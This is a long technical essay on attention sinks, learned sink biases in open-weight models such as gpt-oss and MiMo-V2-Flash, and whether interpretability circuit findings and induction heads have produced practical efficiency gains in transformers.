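"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" uses sliding-window re-computation as its speed baseline because it was the only alternative with acceptable quality on very long texts. A plain sliding window is as efficient as StreamingLLM but fails once it drops the first tokens, and full attention fails once the text exceeds the model's training length. The paper also describes re-computation as impractical for real streaming. Replacing an ordinary chatbot's cache with StreamingLLM would not have produced a 22-fold speedup, and StreamingLLM used about as much memory as re-computation. The practical gain was that a model could keep running on a fixed amount of memory.

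StreamingLLM maintained question-answering accuracy as well as perplexity. Xiao and colleagues joined thousands of school science questions into one continuous stream and had chat versions of Llama-2 answer them in order. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.37% of the easier set correctly with StreamingLLM, compared with 91.29% when given each question separately. It got 0.12% with a plain window and ran out of memory with full attention.

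However, none of these questions depended on earlier ones. In another test, the model had to answer a question every ten lines, and the answer was always 20 lines back, well within the cache. Accuracy stayed reasonable up to almost 120,000 tokens. But if a user mentions an allergy 5,000 tokens before asking for a recipe, a model with a 1,024-token cache can't use that information, because it has already discarded the keys and values for that sentence. DuoAttention, a later method, keeps a full cache only for the heads that need distant text.

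A larger cache did not always lower perplexity. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 9.73 to 9.08 as the cache grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then rose to 9.59 at 4,096. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models did not make full use of the text they had.

Keeping the sink solves the problem of the softmax denominator, but it doesn't identify which other tokens are worth keeping. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), researchers at the Chinese AI company MiniMax trained a model in which each token attends only to the first block of the text and a local window, much as in StreamingLLM. They compared it with a model that attends to the same total number of tokens but chooses blocks by their content. The fixed pattern gave higher perplexity on agent tasks throughout training.

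### Adding one to the denominator

StreamingLLM preserves a habit that models learned by accident. Two months earlier, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, had proposed changing the formula so that they would not need the habit. His blog post was about quantization. Researchers at Qualcomm had traced activation outliers to the softmax function and suggested, among other remedies, gated attention, which can switch off a head's output. Miller thought that this added millions of parameters to fix what he called an off-by-one error. He proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

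$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

Suppose a head compares the current token with three earlier ones and gives each a score of −4, meaning that none is relevant. Under ordinary softmax, the three exponentials are equal, so each token gets a weight of 1/3, just as it would if all three had scored +4. Under Miller's version, each exponential is 0.018 and their sum is 0.055, so the total weight is 0.055/1.055, or about 0.05, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the scores were +4, the exponentials would sum to 164 and the total weight would be 0.99, so a head with something relevant to copy would work almost as before. The ratio between any two weights is the same in both versions.

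Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as putting an invisible token before the text, with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. This token absorbs attention and contributes nothing to the output.

Miller wrote that he was "99.44% sure" the change would remove the outliers, but he ran no experiments and asked others to test it. A few months later, Xiao and colleagues tested its effect on streaming, though not on outliers. They trained three 160-million-parameter models: an ordinary one, one with Miller's softmax, and one with an extra learned token, which they called a sink token, at the start of every training text.

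The ordinary model reached its best perplexity, 18.05, with two initial tokens in the cache. The model with Miller's softmax still relied on the opening tokens of the text. Its perplexity was 29,214 with none of them in the cache, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. The third model reached 18.01 with only its sink token and the recent text. It also scored about the same as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks, including 45.6% against 45.2% on easy science questions. Xiao and colleagues recommended including a sink token in future training runs. Their evidence came from very small models, but a single extra token adds little overhead.

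### From a constant to a learned bias

Miller's constant fixes the invisible token's score at 0. A learned sink bias replaces it with a number *b* that training sets separately for each head *h*:

$$a^{(h)}_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s^{(h)}_{tj})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m \le t} \exp(s^{(h)}_{tm})}$$

Here *s* is the usual score, the product of query and key divided by √*d*. When *b* is 0, exp(*b*) is 1 and the formula is the same as Miller's. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes models that start training with *b* set to 0.

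The bias sets how high the scores must be before the head has much effect. In the example, Miller's softmax gave a total weight of 0.05 because all three scores were −4. With a bias of 4, scores of 0 would give the same total weight, so the scores don't have to be as far below zero for the head's output to be small.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a proof that a learned sink bias is equivalent to ordinary softmax followed by a gate. If *Z* is the sum of the exponentials for the real tokens, their total weight is

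$$\frac{Z}{e^{b} + Z} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln Z - b)}} = \sigma(\ln Z - b)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The head computes its usual weighted average and then multiplies the result by this factor. If the scores are high, the factor is close to 1. If they are all well below the bias, it is close to 0.

This partly answers an objection in *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) that the sink term does not depend on the input, which limits a model's ability to adapt it to the context. Although the bias is the same for every token and text, *Z* changes with the text, so the fraction of attention that the sink absorbs changes too. However, the gate can use only the overall level of the scores. If a head should output nothing for a token despite a high score, it cannot raise its bias for that token alone.

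### What gpt-oss uses, and whose idea it was

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. Each of their attention heads has a learned sink bias. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so these biases add 2,304 parameters to a model with 116.8 billion.

The design suits these models because half of their attention layers let each token attend only to a window of 128 tokens, while the layers in between let it attend to the whole text. In a windowed layer, almost no later token in a long text can attend to the first token, so the first token cannot serve as a sink. *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds security controls to the attention of gpt-oss, points out that the learned sink remains available whatever the window. The model computes the sink's share of the attention and discards it, without rescaling the other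 weights to sum to one.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the bias in a single sentence, as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", with a citation for each, and as allowing a head to attend to no tokens. The card doesn't compare models with and without the bias, so it gives no evidence of how much the bias helped.

*How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, published within days by MIT HAN Lab, the group behind StreamingLLM, describes the bias as a design choice that the model card "explicitly attributes to our StreamingLLM work". OpenAI's wording is weaker, because "similar to" describes only a resemblance, and the same sentence also mentions off-by-one attention.

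The mathematics is also closer to Miller's proposal. The lab acknowledges in the same post that its own sink token has a key that each query can match to a different degree, while OpenAI's bias is one number for all queries. *Affine-Scaled Attention* presents the gpt-oss bias as a learnable version of Miller's constant. Xiao and colleagues had already discussed and tested Miller's formula in 2023. OpenAI evidently knew of both ideas, but it did not explain in the card how its engineers arrived at the design.

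MIT HAN Lab also speculates that the bias helped OpenAI compress these models by preventing activation outliers. OpenAI stored the weights of the feed-forward networks, which make up over 90% of the parameters, at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. But this method compresses weights, and outliers cause the most error when engineers round activations. Fewer outliers might still help, because a large activation amplifies the rounding error in the weights it is multiplied by. OpenAI doesn't mention this connection, and it also trained the models with the compressed weights in place, which would reduce the loss of quality by itself.

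### Does the bias make short windows usable?

Xiaomi published the comparison that OpenAI left out. Its MiMo-V2-Flash model has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, 39 of which have a window of 128 tokens, so only the other nine need to store keys and values for the whole text. Xiaomi reports that this reduces cache memory and attention computation nearly sixfold for long texts. Counting layers alone gives a reduction of 48/9, or a little over fivefold.

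Earlier models had lost quality with windows this short in so many layers. To see whether a learned sink bias would prevent the loss, Xiaomi trained several versions of a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, each on 250 billion tokens, and tested them on general knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA), reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH):

| Attention design | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
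|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer attends to the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink bias | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, with sink bias | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Without the bias, the model with short windows scored 2.4 points lower than full attention on MMLU and 2.3 points lower on BBH. With the bias, it scored slightly higher than full attention on all five tests. Xiaomi reports only one score per test for each design, so leads of a point or less may be noise, but adding the bias to the windowed model improved four of the five scores and left the other unchanged.

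The evidence for long texts is weaker. The windowed model with the bias matched full attention at 89.4% on a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, and scored 34.4 against full attention's 32.5 on a second test. Xiaomi credits the bias with preserving long-context ability, but it published no long-text results for the windowed model without the bias, so these results can't separate the bias's effect from that of the nine layers that still use full attention. Window length also mattered, since a model with the bias and a longer window of 512 tokens scored only 19.6 on the second test.

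The windows save memory, and the bias, which saves none itself, recovers the quality they would otherwise lose. Together they count as an efficiency gain, at least on the general benchmarks.

MiniMax tested a gpt-oss-style sink bias in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. In some heads the new sink absorbed most of the surplus attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on agent tasks did not improve consistently, so MiniMax left the bias out of the final design to avoid the extra complexity.

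The results may differ because the two companies used different kinds of attention. In Xiaomi's windowed layers, nearly all later tokens cannot attend to the first token, so a head without a bias has no permanent place for surplus attention. In MiniMax's design, every token can attend to the first block if the model selects it. The researchers at first forced the model to include that block, following earlier work on sinks, but then found that the model nearly always selected it anyway. Most scores barely changed when they dropped the rule. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two companies also used different models and benchmarks.

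### Which models and libraries have adopted sinks?

Sink-preserving caches spread quickly after the StreamingLLM paper appeared in September 2023. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added the method to its Extension for Transformers in October, and Hugging Face added it to its Transformers library in December. Days later, other researchers used it for continuous text generation on an iPhone. Nvidia added it to TensorRT-LLM in January 2024. In all these libraries, the method is an option developers can switch on for an existing model.

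A learned sink bias, by contrast, is part of the model, so everyone who runs the model uses it. Xiaomi says it followed the design of OpenAI's gpt-oss when it included one in MiMo-V2-Flash, and it kept the bias in *MiMo-V2.5*, a multimodal successor. DeepSeek's V4 models also have a learned sink for each head, and their attention includes a 128-token window. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, cites the gpt-oss card. At least three developers have therefore released open-weight models with learned sinks, and all of these models use short windows. Developers of closed models rarely publish such details, so we can't tell how common the bias is in their models.

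Libraries that run these models must compute the bias correctly, because leaving it out would change the model's learned attention weights. LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used serving system, could run Xiaomi's model from its release in December 2025. SGLang's usage guide, *MiMo-V2-Flash*, lists the sink bias among the model's main features. NVIDIA's *MiMo-V2-Flash* documents support for the same model in the company's NeMo AutoModel library. vLLM runs DeepSeek-V4.

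### Registers in vision transformers

Researchers found a similar pattern in vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. Su and colleagues describe the sinks in these models as usually being patches of plain background, such as sky or a blank wall. Each patch can attend to both earlier and later patches, so the first patch has no special advantage.

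A group at Meta studied these patches the same summer that Xiao was an intern there working on StreamingLLM. They concluded that the models were storing intermediate results in uninformative patches and losing information about what those patches showed. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to every image. The model processes them along with the patches and discards them at the end.

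Registers resemble the sink token that Xiao and colleagues added to their small language models, since both are extra learned tokens that serve a function ordinary tokens would otherwise serve. A learned sink bias can absorb attention but, unlike either token, can't store anything. Darcet and colleagues added registers for a different purpose, to get cleaner image features, and each register adds a little computation because it is one more token to process.

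## What have circuit findings shown, and what happened when they were used for efficiency?

Anyone who prints out a model's activations or attention weights can see outlier columns and attention sinks. Circuits are harder to find, because a researcher has to choose a behaviour, alter the model's components and measure which changes affect the behaviour.

### How researchers find and check circuits

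*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment, activation patching. It needs two prompts of the same form with different answers, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a version ending in "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The researcher runs the model on the altered sentence and saves every component's output, then runs it on the original sentence but replaces one component's output with the saved one. If the model's preference for "Mary" weakens, that component matters for the task.

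Researchers usually measure the preference as a logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on such sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

Patching every connection separately takes a full run of the model for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

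$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of component *u* on the two prompts, and the derivative measures how much the task score *L* changes with a small change in the input of component *v*. The estimate assumes that a large change has proportionally the same effect as a small one, which is often false. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as fast but unfaithful to the full model. The paper also discusses an alternative, edge pruning, which learns which connections it can switch off. Edge pruning is more faithful but takes much more computation.

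Researchers call a circuit faithful if it passes the knockout test that Wang and colleagues used. A circuit's score on this test depends on whether the missing outputs are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit in GPT-2 small backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, to separate a head's direct effect on the prediction from its effect on later heads.

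Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, do the copying and give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. Four other heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", mostly by passing on the position where the repeated name first occurred. Some of the nine heads that detect the repetition are induction heads. These normally find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, but here they supply a position.

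Two more heads lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would avoid large penalties for confident mistakes during training. The remaining eight are the backup heads, which compensate so well that knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

The 26 heads together gave a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit was 87% faithful, but it failed the completeness test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should have the same effect. This held for random sets of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference.

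Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to make a prediction. Since the model finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when a sentence repeats both names. When they inserted "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

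### Why an engineer can't delete the other 118 heads

The circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 82%, but deleting them would remove only about a fifth of the model's parameters. Each head has four matrices of 768 by 64 numbers, so the 118 heads contain about 23 million of the model's 117 million parameters. Most of the other parameters are in the feed-forward blocks and the token embeddings, which Wang and colleagues left intact when they isolated the circuit. When they separately knocked out all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

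They also replaced heads' outputs with averages instead of deleting any heads. The averages came from sentences built on the same template, so they preserved information such as where the names and verbs are. Arbitrary text has no such template. Setting the outputs to zero, which is closer to deletion, gave noisy results even on their own sentences.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the heads with the smallest weights from GPT-2. Perplexity on simple children's stories rose from 11.54 for the intact model to 41.24 with half the heads removed and 83.79 with 70% removed. Removing 70% at random raised it to 538. They didn't retrain the model, and retraining might have repaired some of the damage. Still, the heads outside any one circuit clearly contribute to the model's predictions.

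An engineer who needed only this one behaviour would use fewer resources by training a small model than by cutting down GPT-2. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained small models only on a symbolic version of the task. A model with one layer, two attention heads and no feed-forward block reached perfect accuracy.

### Modular addition, automated search and attribution graphs

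Some researchers have explained a whole model, but only a very small one. Barez and colleagues list modular arithmetic in toy models among the field's early results on transformers. The best-known case is a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the model had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a few frequencies *w*, it computes the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb* and combines them with a school identity:

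$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The score for each possible answer *c* is then roughly a sum of terms cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, and the terms partly cancel for other answers. This is among the most complete explanations of a neural network, but it doesn't improve efficiency because a processor can already add two numbers far faster than a transformer can.

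For larger models, researchers automated the search for circuits. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes through the model's graph and removes each edge whose removal barely changes the task score. This requires running the model for every candidate edge. In the head-level graphs of *Circuit Condensation*, GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 43,993. That paper compares methods on 32 combinations of task and model, and running ACDC was feasible on only eight.

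Anthropic's attribution graphs can follow more complicated behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The researchers trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward neurons. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, and the researchers traced how they influence one another on a single prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, it answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active before it began that line.

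Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts.

The replacement model can't be used to save compute, either. It takes its attention patterns from the original model and adds correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Both differ from prompt to prompt, so the original model has to run on each prompt first.

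### Does removing an edge save any computation?

Circuit papers often report that they removed more than 90% of a model's edges, which sounds like compression. But an edge in these graphs isn't a stored connection that a GPU could skip. GPT-2's 2,041 edges run from 157 writers (the token embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 feed-forward blocks) to 25 readers (the inputs of the 24 blocks and of the final prediction). In the ordinary model, each writer adds its output to the residual stream and each reader uses the sum. To remove edges, the software has to give every reader *r* a sum of its own. *Circuit Condensation* writes it as

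$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[ z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde{a}_w \right]$$

where $a_w$ is the output of writer *w* on the real prompt, $\tilde{a}_w$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 for an edge that stays and 0 for one that goes. A head with 19 of its 20 outgoing edges removed still has to compute its full output for the last one. The software also needs the outputs on the altered prompt, and it can no longer keep a single running sum. A circuit with few edges therefore takes more work to run than the whole model.

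Removing entire heads or neurons, by contrast, reduces the GPU's work if an engineer rebuilds the weight matrices without them, because the matrices are then smaller. Many experiments only set the weights to zero, which saves no work because the GPU still multiplies by the zeros.

When papers on circuit discovery report a speedup, it is usually in the search for the circuit. Gu and colleagues made their search 46% faster by using attribution patching to discard unpromising edges before edge pruning began. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that edge pruning took 2,756 seconds and 33 gigabytes of memory. Its own method switches off whole blocks, heads and neurons instead of edges, which is closer to what an engineer could use. On the indirect-object task in Llama models, it could again remove far less of the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the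 weights, than of the attention.

### Pruning by attribution

The idea of deleting the parts of a model that matter least to a task is older than the indirect-object circuit. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) scored each neuron by its contribution to a task and deleted the lowest-scoring ones in every layer, without retraining. In most cases, this did better than other pruning methods on the tasks tested. But it produces a separate compressed model for each task, so a company with ten tasks would have to store and serve ten models, whereas a single 8-bit version of the original model still does everything the original did.

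The choice of heads makes a large difference. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes experiments that removed heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models to stop them reciting their training data. Pruning heads at random raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82. Pruning heads identified as redundant on a benchmark preserved performance on that benchmark, and in several cases improved it. This is a weak test, because the same benchmark was used to choose the heads. The experiments also aimed to reduce memorisation, not to make the models faster.

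Reasoning tasks are a harder test. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the claim in its title on school mathematics, two question-answering benchmarks and ordinary text prediction. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports problems with the underlying measurement of importance in models that write out their reasoning. Pruning neurons by their effect on the final answer, the obvious approach, destroyed reasoning accuracy while hardly changing perplexity. The effects of single neurons also cancelled one another, so the researchers could not locate what mattered in groups smaller than about 100 neurons. They also could not separate the neurons that mattered for reasoning from those that mattered for everything. They present these findings as rules for measuring importance properly,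 and a better score may well avoid the loss of accuracy.

An engineer who checked only perplexity would have missed that damage. Faumi and Sumanathilaka use the indirect-object circuit to look for similar cases. After they removed 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, chosen by weight size, all 26 heads of the circuit were still in place, but the name-mover heads now attended to the wrong name, and the model chose the correct name only 17.7% of the time. Its perplexity was 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a model with 30% of its heads removed at random, even though that model did better at choosing the name. This is weaker evidence against perplexity than they suggest, because anyone comparing 74.6 with the original 11.54 would have rejected both models. It does show that a known circuit can be used to check a model that was compressed by other means.

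### Fine-tuning only part of a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a new purpose. If a circuit already performs most of the computation a task needs, it might be enough to train only that circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) applies this idea to low-resource languages, updating only the normalization layers and the heads in a discovered circuit. These make up about 2.4% of the parameters in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The method's main purpose is to control what changes during training.

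CircuitLoRA, from *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), builds on LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. CircuitLoRA uses larger matrices in the five layers where the circuit changes most. It reached 82.7% accuracy on arithmetic problems, more than standard LoRA, with fewer trained parameters. However, it finds those layers by comparing the circuit before and after fine-tuning, so users have to fine-tune the model once before they can apply CircuitLoRA.

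Training fewer parameters also saves less than it seems to. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, timed seven methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and a teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. Five of the seven were:

| Method | Share of weights trained | TeraFLOPs per epoch | Seconds per epoch |
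|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 52.6 | 3.73 |
| GPS | 0.3% | 52.6 | 3.75 |
| LoRA | 0.4% | 36.0 | 2.75 |
| Pro-VPT | 0.1% | 79.3 | 6.31 |
| Circuit Fine-Tuning | 17% | 42.6 | 2.89 |

GPS changes 0.3% of the weights but computes gradients for all of them before discarding most, so it costs as much as full fine-tuning.

The last row is Kialy and Ben-Artzi's own method, which comes closest to a real efficiency gain from circuit research. Before training, it scores each of the model's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks with attribution patching on 32 images, using image patches in shuffled order as the altered input. It then trains only the highest-scoring parts. The method is more efficient because it needs fewer epochs. On a standard set of 19 image tasks, it reached its best accuracy after 24 epochs on average, compared with 35 to 72 for the six alternatives. Its accuracy was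 73.6%, about the same as the best alternative's 73.7%. To reach a given target accuracy, the most efficient alternative needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as much computation, depending on the target, and 1.6 to 3.8 times as long.

The scores seem to account for much of the speed. In a test on everyday images, training the selected parts gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for randomly chosen parts of the same total size. Two other possible explanations for the speed are that the rival methods came with settings meant for long training runs and that they train far fewer weights. Kialy and Ben-Artzi tested both explanations on six of the tasks by retuning the rivals for short runs and, where possible, letting them train as many weights as the score-based method. None of the rivals overtook it.

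The gain has limits. Peak memory was 24.8 gigabytes, up from 21.7 with full fine-tuning, because the scoring step stores many activations. The finished model has the same size and speed as before. Each task had only 1,000 training images, so a typical run lasted little more than a minute. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds for a large language model. Kialy and Ben-Artzi also don't claim that the selected parts causally explain anything. They don't trace the connections between these parts or determine what any head does. The method uses a scoring tool from circuit research, but it doesn't use any discovered circuit.

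### How firm is the negative result?

There is no known clear case of engineers using an explained circuit to make a general-purpose language model smaller or faster at nearly equal quality. Such cases may still exist, because AI companies publish little about how they compress and serve their models, and a circuit finding may have guided an engineer who never cited it.

The literature is also large, and parts of it describe the record more favourably. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers and names alignment, capability and efficiency as three areas where interpretability has led to tangible improvements. But it defines interpretability broadly, so the gains it counts needn't involve a circuit. Circuit discovery is one of six ways it lists of locating the relevant parts of a model. Another is to look for large magnitudes, which is how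 researchers found the outliers. The negative result here concerns only circuits, and one well-measured example would overturn it.

### Clearer circuits at a higher cost

Some researchers have instead given up efficiency to get circuits they can understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This left each neuron with few enough connections for a researcher to follow.

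A search for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the correct single or double quotation mark has only nine edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

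Another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, contains an attention sink. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a later head compares the result with the sink's fixed score. If the average is too low, the attention goes to the sink and the later head adds almost nothing, much as a learned sink bias switches off a head in gpt-oss. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

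These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary ones of comparable capability. This is partly because GPUs multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed from zeros scattered at random among them. Software that skips the zeros could help, but training would then also have to skip most of the gradients, which is difficult. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but consider such networks "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks". They hope to build a series of understandable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

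*Circuit Condensation*, from August 2026, produces small circuits with less compute by starting from an existing model. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining edges, then trains a small LoRA adapter until the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's predictions. The method undoes the cut if task accuracy falls by more than five percentage points or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than those found by the best search of an unmodified model. For the indirect-object task, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, compared with 61 in a comparable circuit from the unmodified model. Of those 24 heads, 17 had roles that Wang and colleagues had described.

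If a circuit is small, a computer can test every subset of its edges to see whether fewer would be enough. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 edges has more than any computer could test. Of the 19 condensed circuits small enough for this check, 11 needed every edge. The models run no faster, because they keep all their attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

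## Are induction heads and retrieval heads exceptions?

Retrieval heads and induction heads complicate the negative result about circuits. Identifying retrieval heads led to measured savings of memory and time in existing models, because engineers can use their locations to decide what to keep in the KV cache. Induction heads gave researchers a test for new architectures, and several released models descend from designs that had to pass it. Induction heads had a wider influence than retrieval heads, but their share of the resulting efficiency is much harder to estimate.

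### How two heads complete a pattern

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models with attention but no feed-forward blocks. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for them in larger models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*).

In the text "blue fox ran past blue", an induction head can help the model predict that "fox" comes next. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward, so the vector for "fox" also records that "blue" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "blue" that matches the key for "fox", because "fox" came right after the first "blue". The head then attends to "fox", copies it and raises its score as the next token.

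The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so "blue fox" doesn't need to appear in the training data. It does need two layers, because in a one-layer transformer the key for "fox" depends only on "fox" and its position, so the head can't find "fox" by looking for "blue".

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as getting better at prediction as a text goes on. They measured it as the difference between the model's loss on the 50th token and its loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the natural-log unit of loss. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it jumped to about 0.4, so the model gave the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and neither change happened in one-layer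 models.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 knockouts of single heads. In small attention-only models, knocking out the induction heads removed nearly all in-context learning. They have no such experiments for their largest models, and they describe their evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in those models as correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed a more abstract task. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German.

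### Smeared keys

To test the link more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. They mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has one trainable number α, and the sigmoid σ turns it into a mixing proportion. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key for "fox" is almost the same as the ordinary key for "blue". A query that matches "blue" then attends to "fox" without needing an earlier head.

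With these smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than with ordinary keys. This is a rare case of a circuit finding that led directly to an architectural change with a predicted effect. The change also adds only one number per head. But Olsson and colleagues made it to test a hypothesis about in-context learning, and they didn't measure whether it saved training compute.

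### H3 and the search for a replacement for attention

Other researchers wanted to replace attention, because comparing every token with every earlier one becomes expensive in long texts. One candidate was the state space model, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the input for token *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the summary, or state, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the output. Training sets the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes, so there is no growing KV cache, but everything the model will need later has to fit into the state.

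State space models predicted text less well than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a text of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then, given "a", has to output "2". Two state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did poorly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across the text.

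They designed a layer called H3 to supply both:

$$y = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are queries, keys and values, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Suppose the text is "a 3 b 5 a" and one part of the layer handles the key "a". The shift model delays its input by one step, so when the layer reaches "3" it has a signal that the previous token was "a". The first multiplication uses this signal to let "3" through and block "5", which followed "b". The diagonal model stores the 3. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs it.

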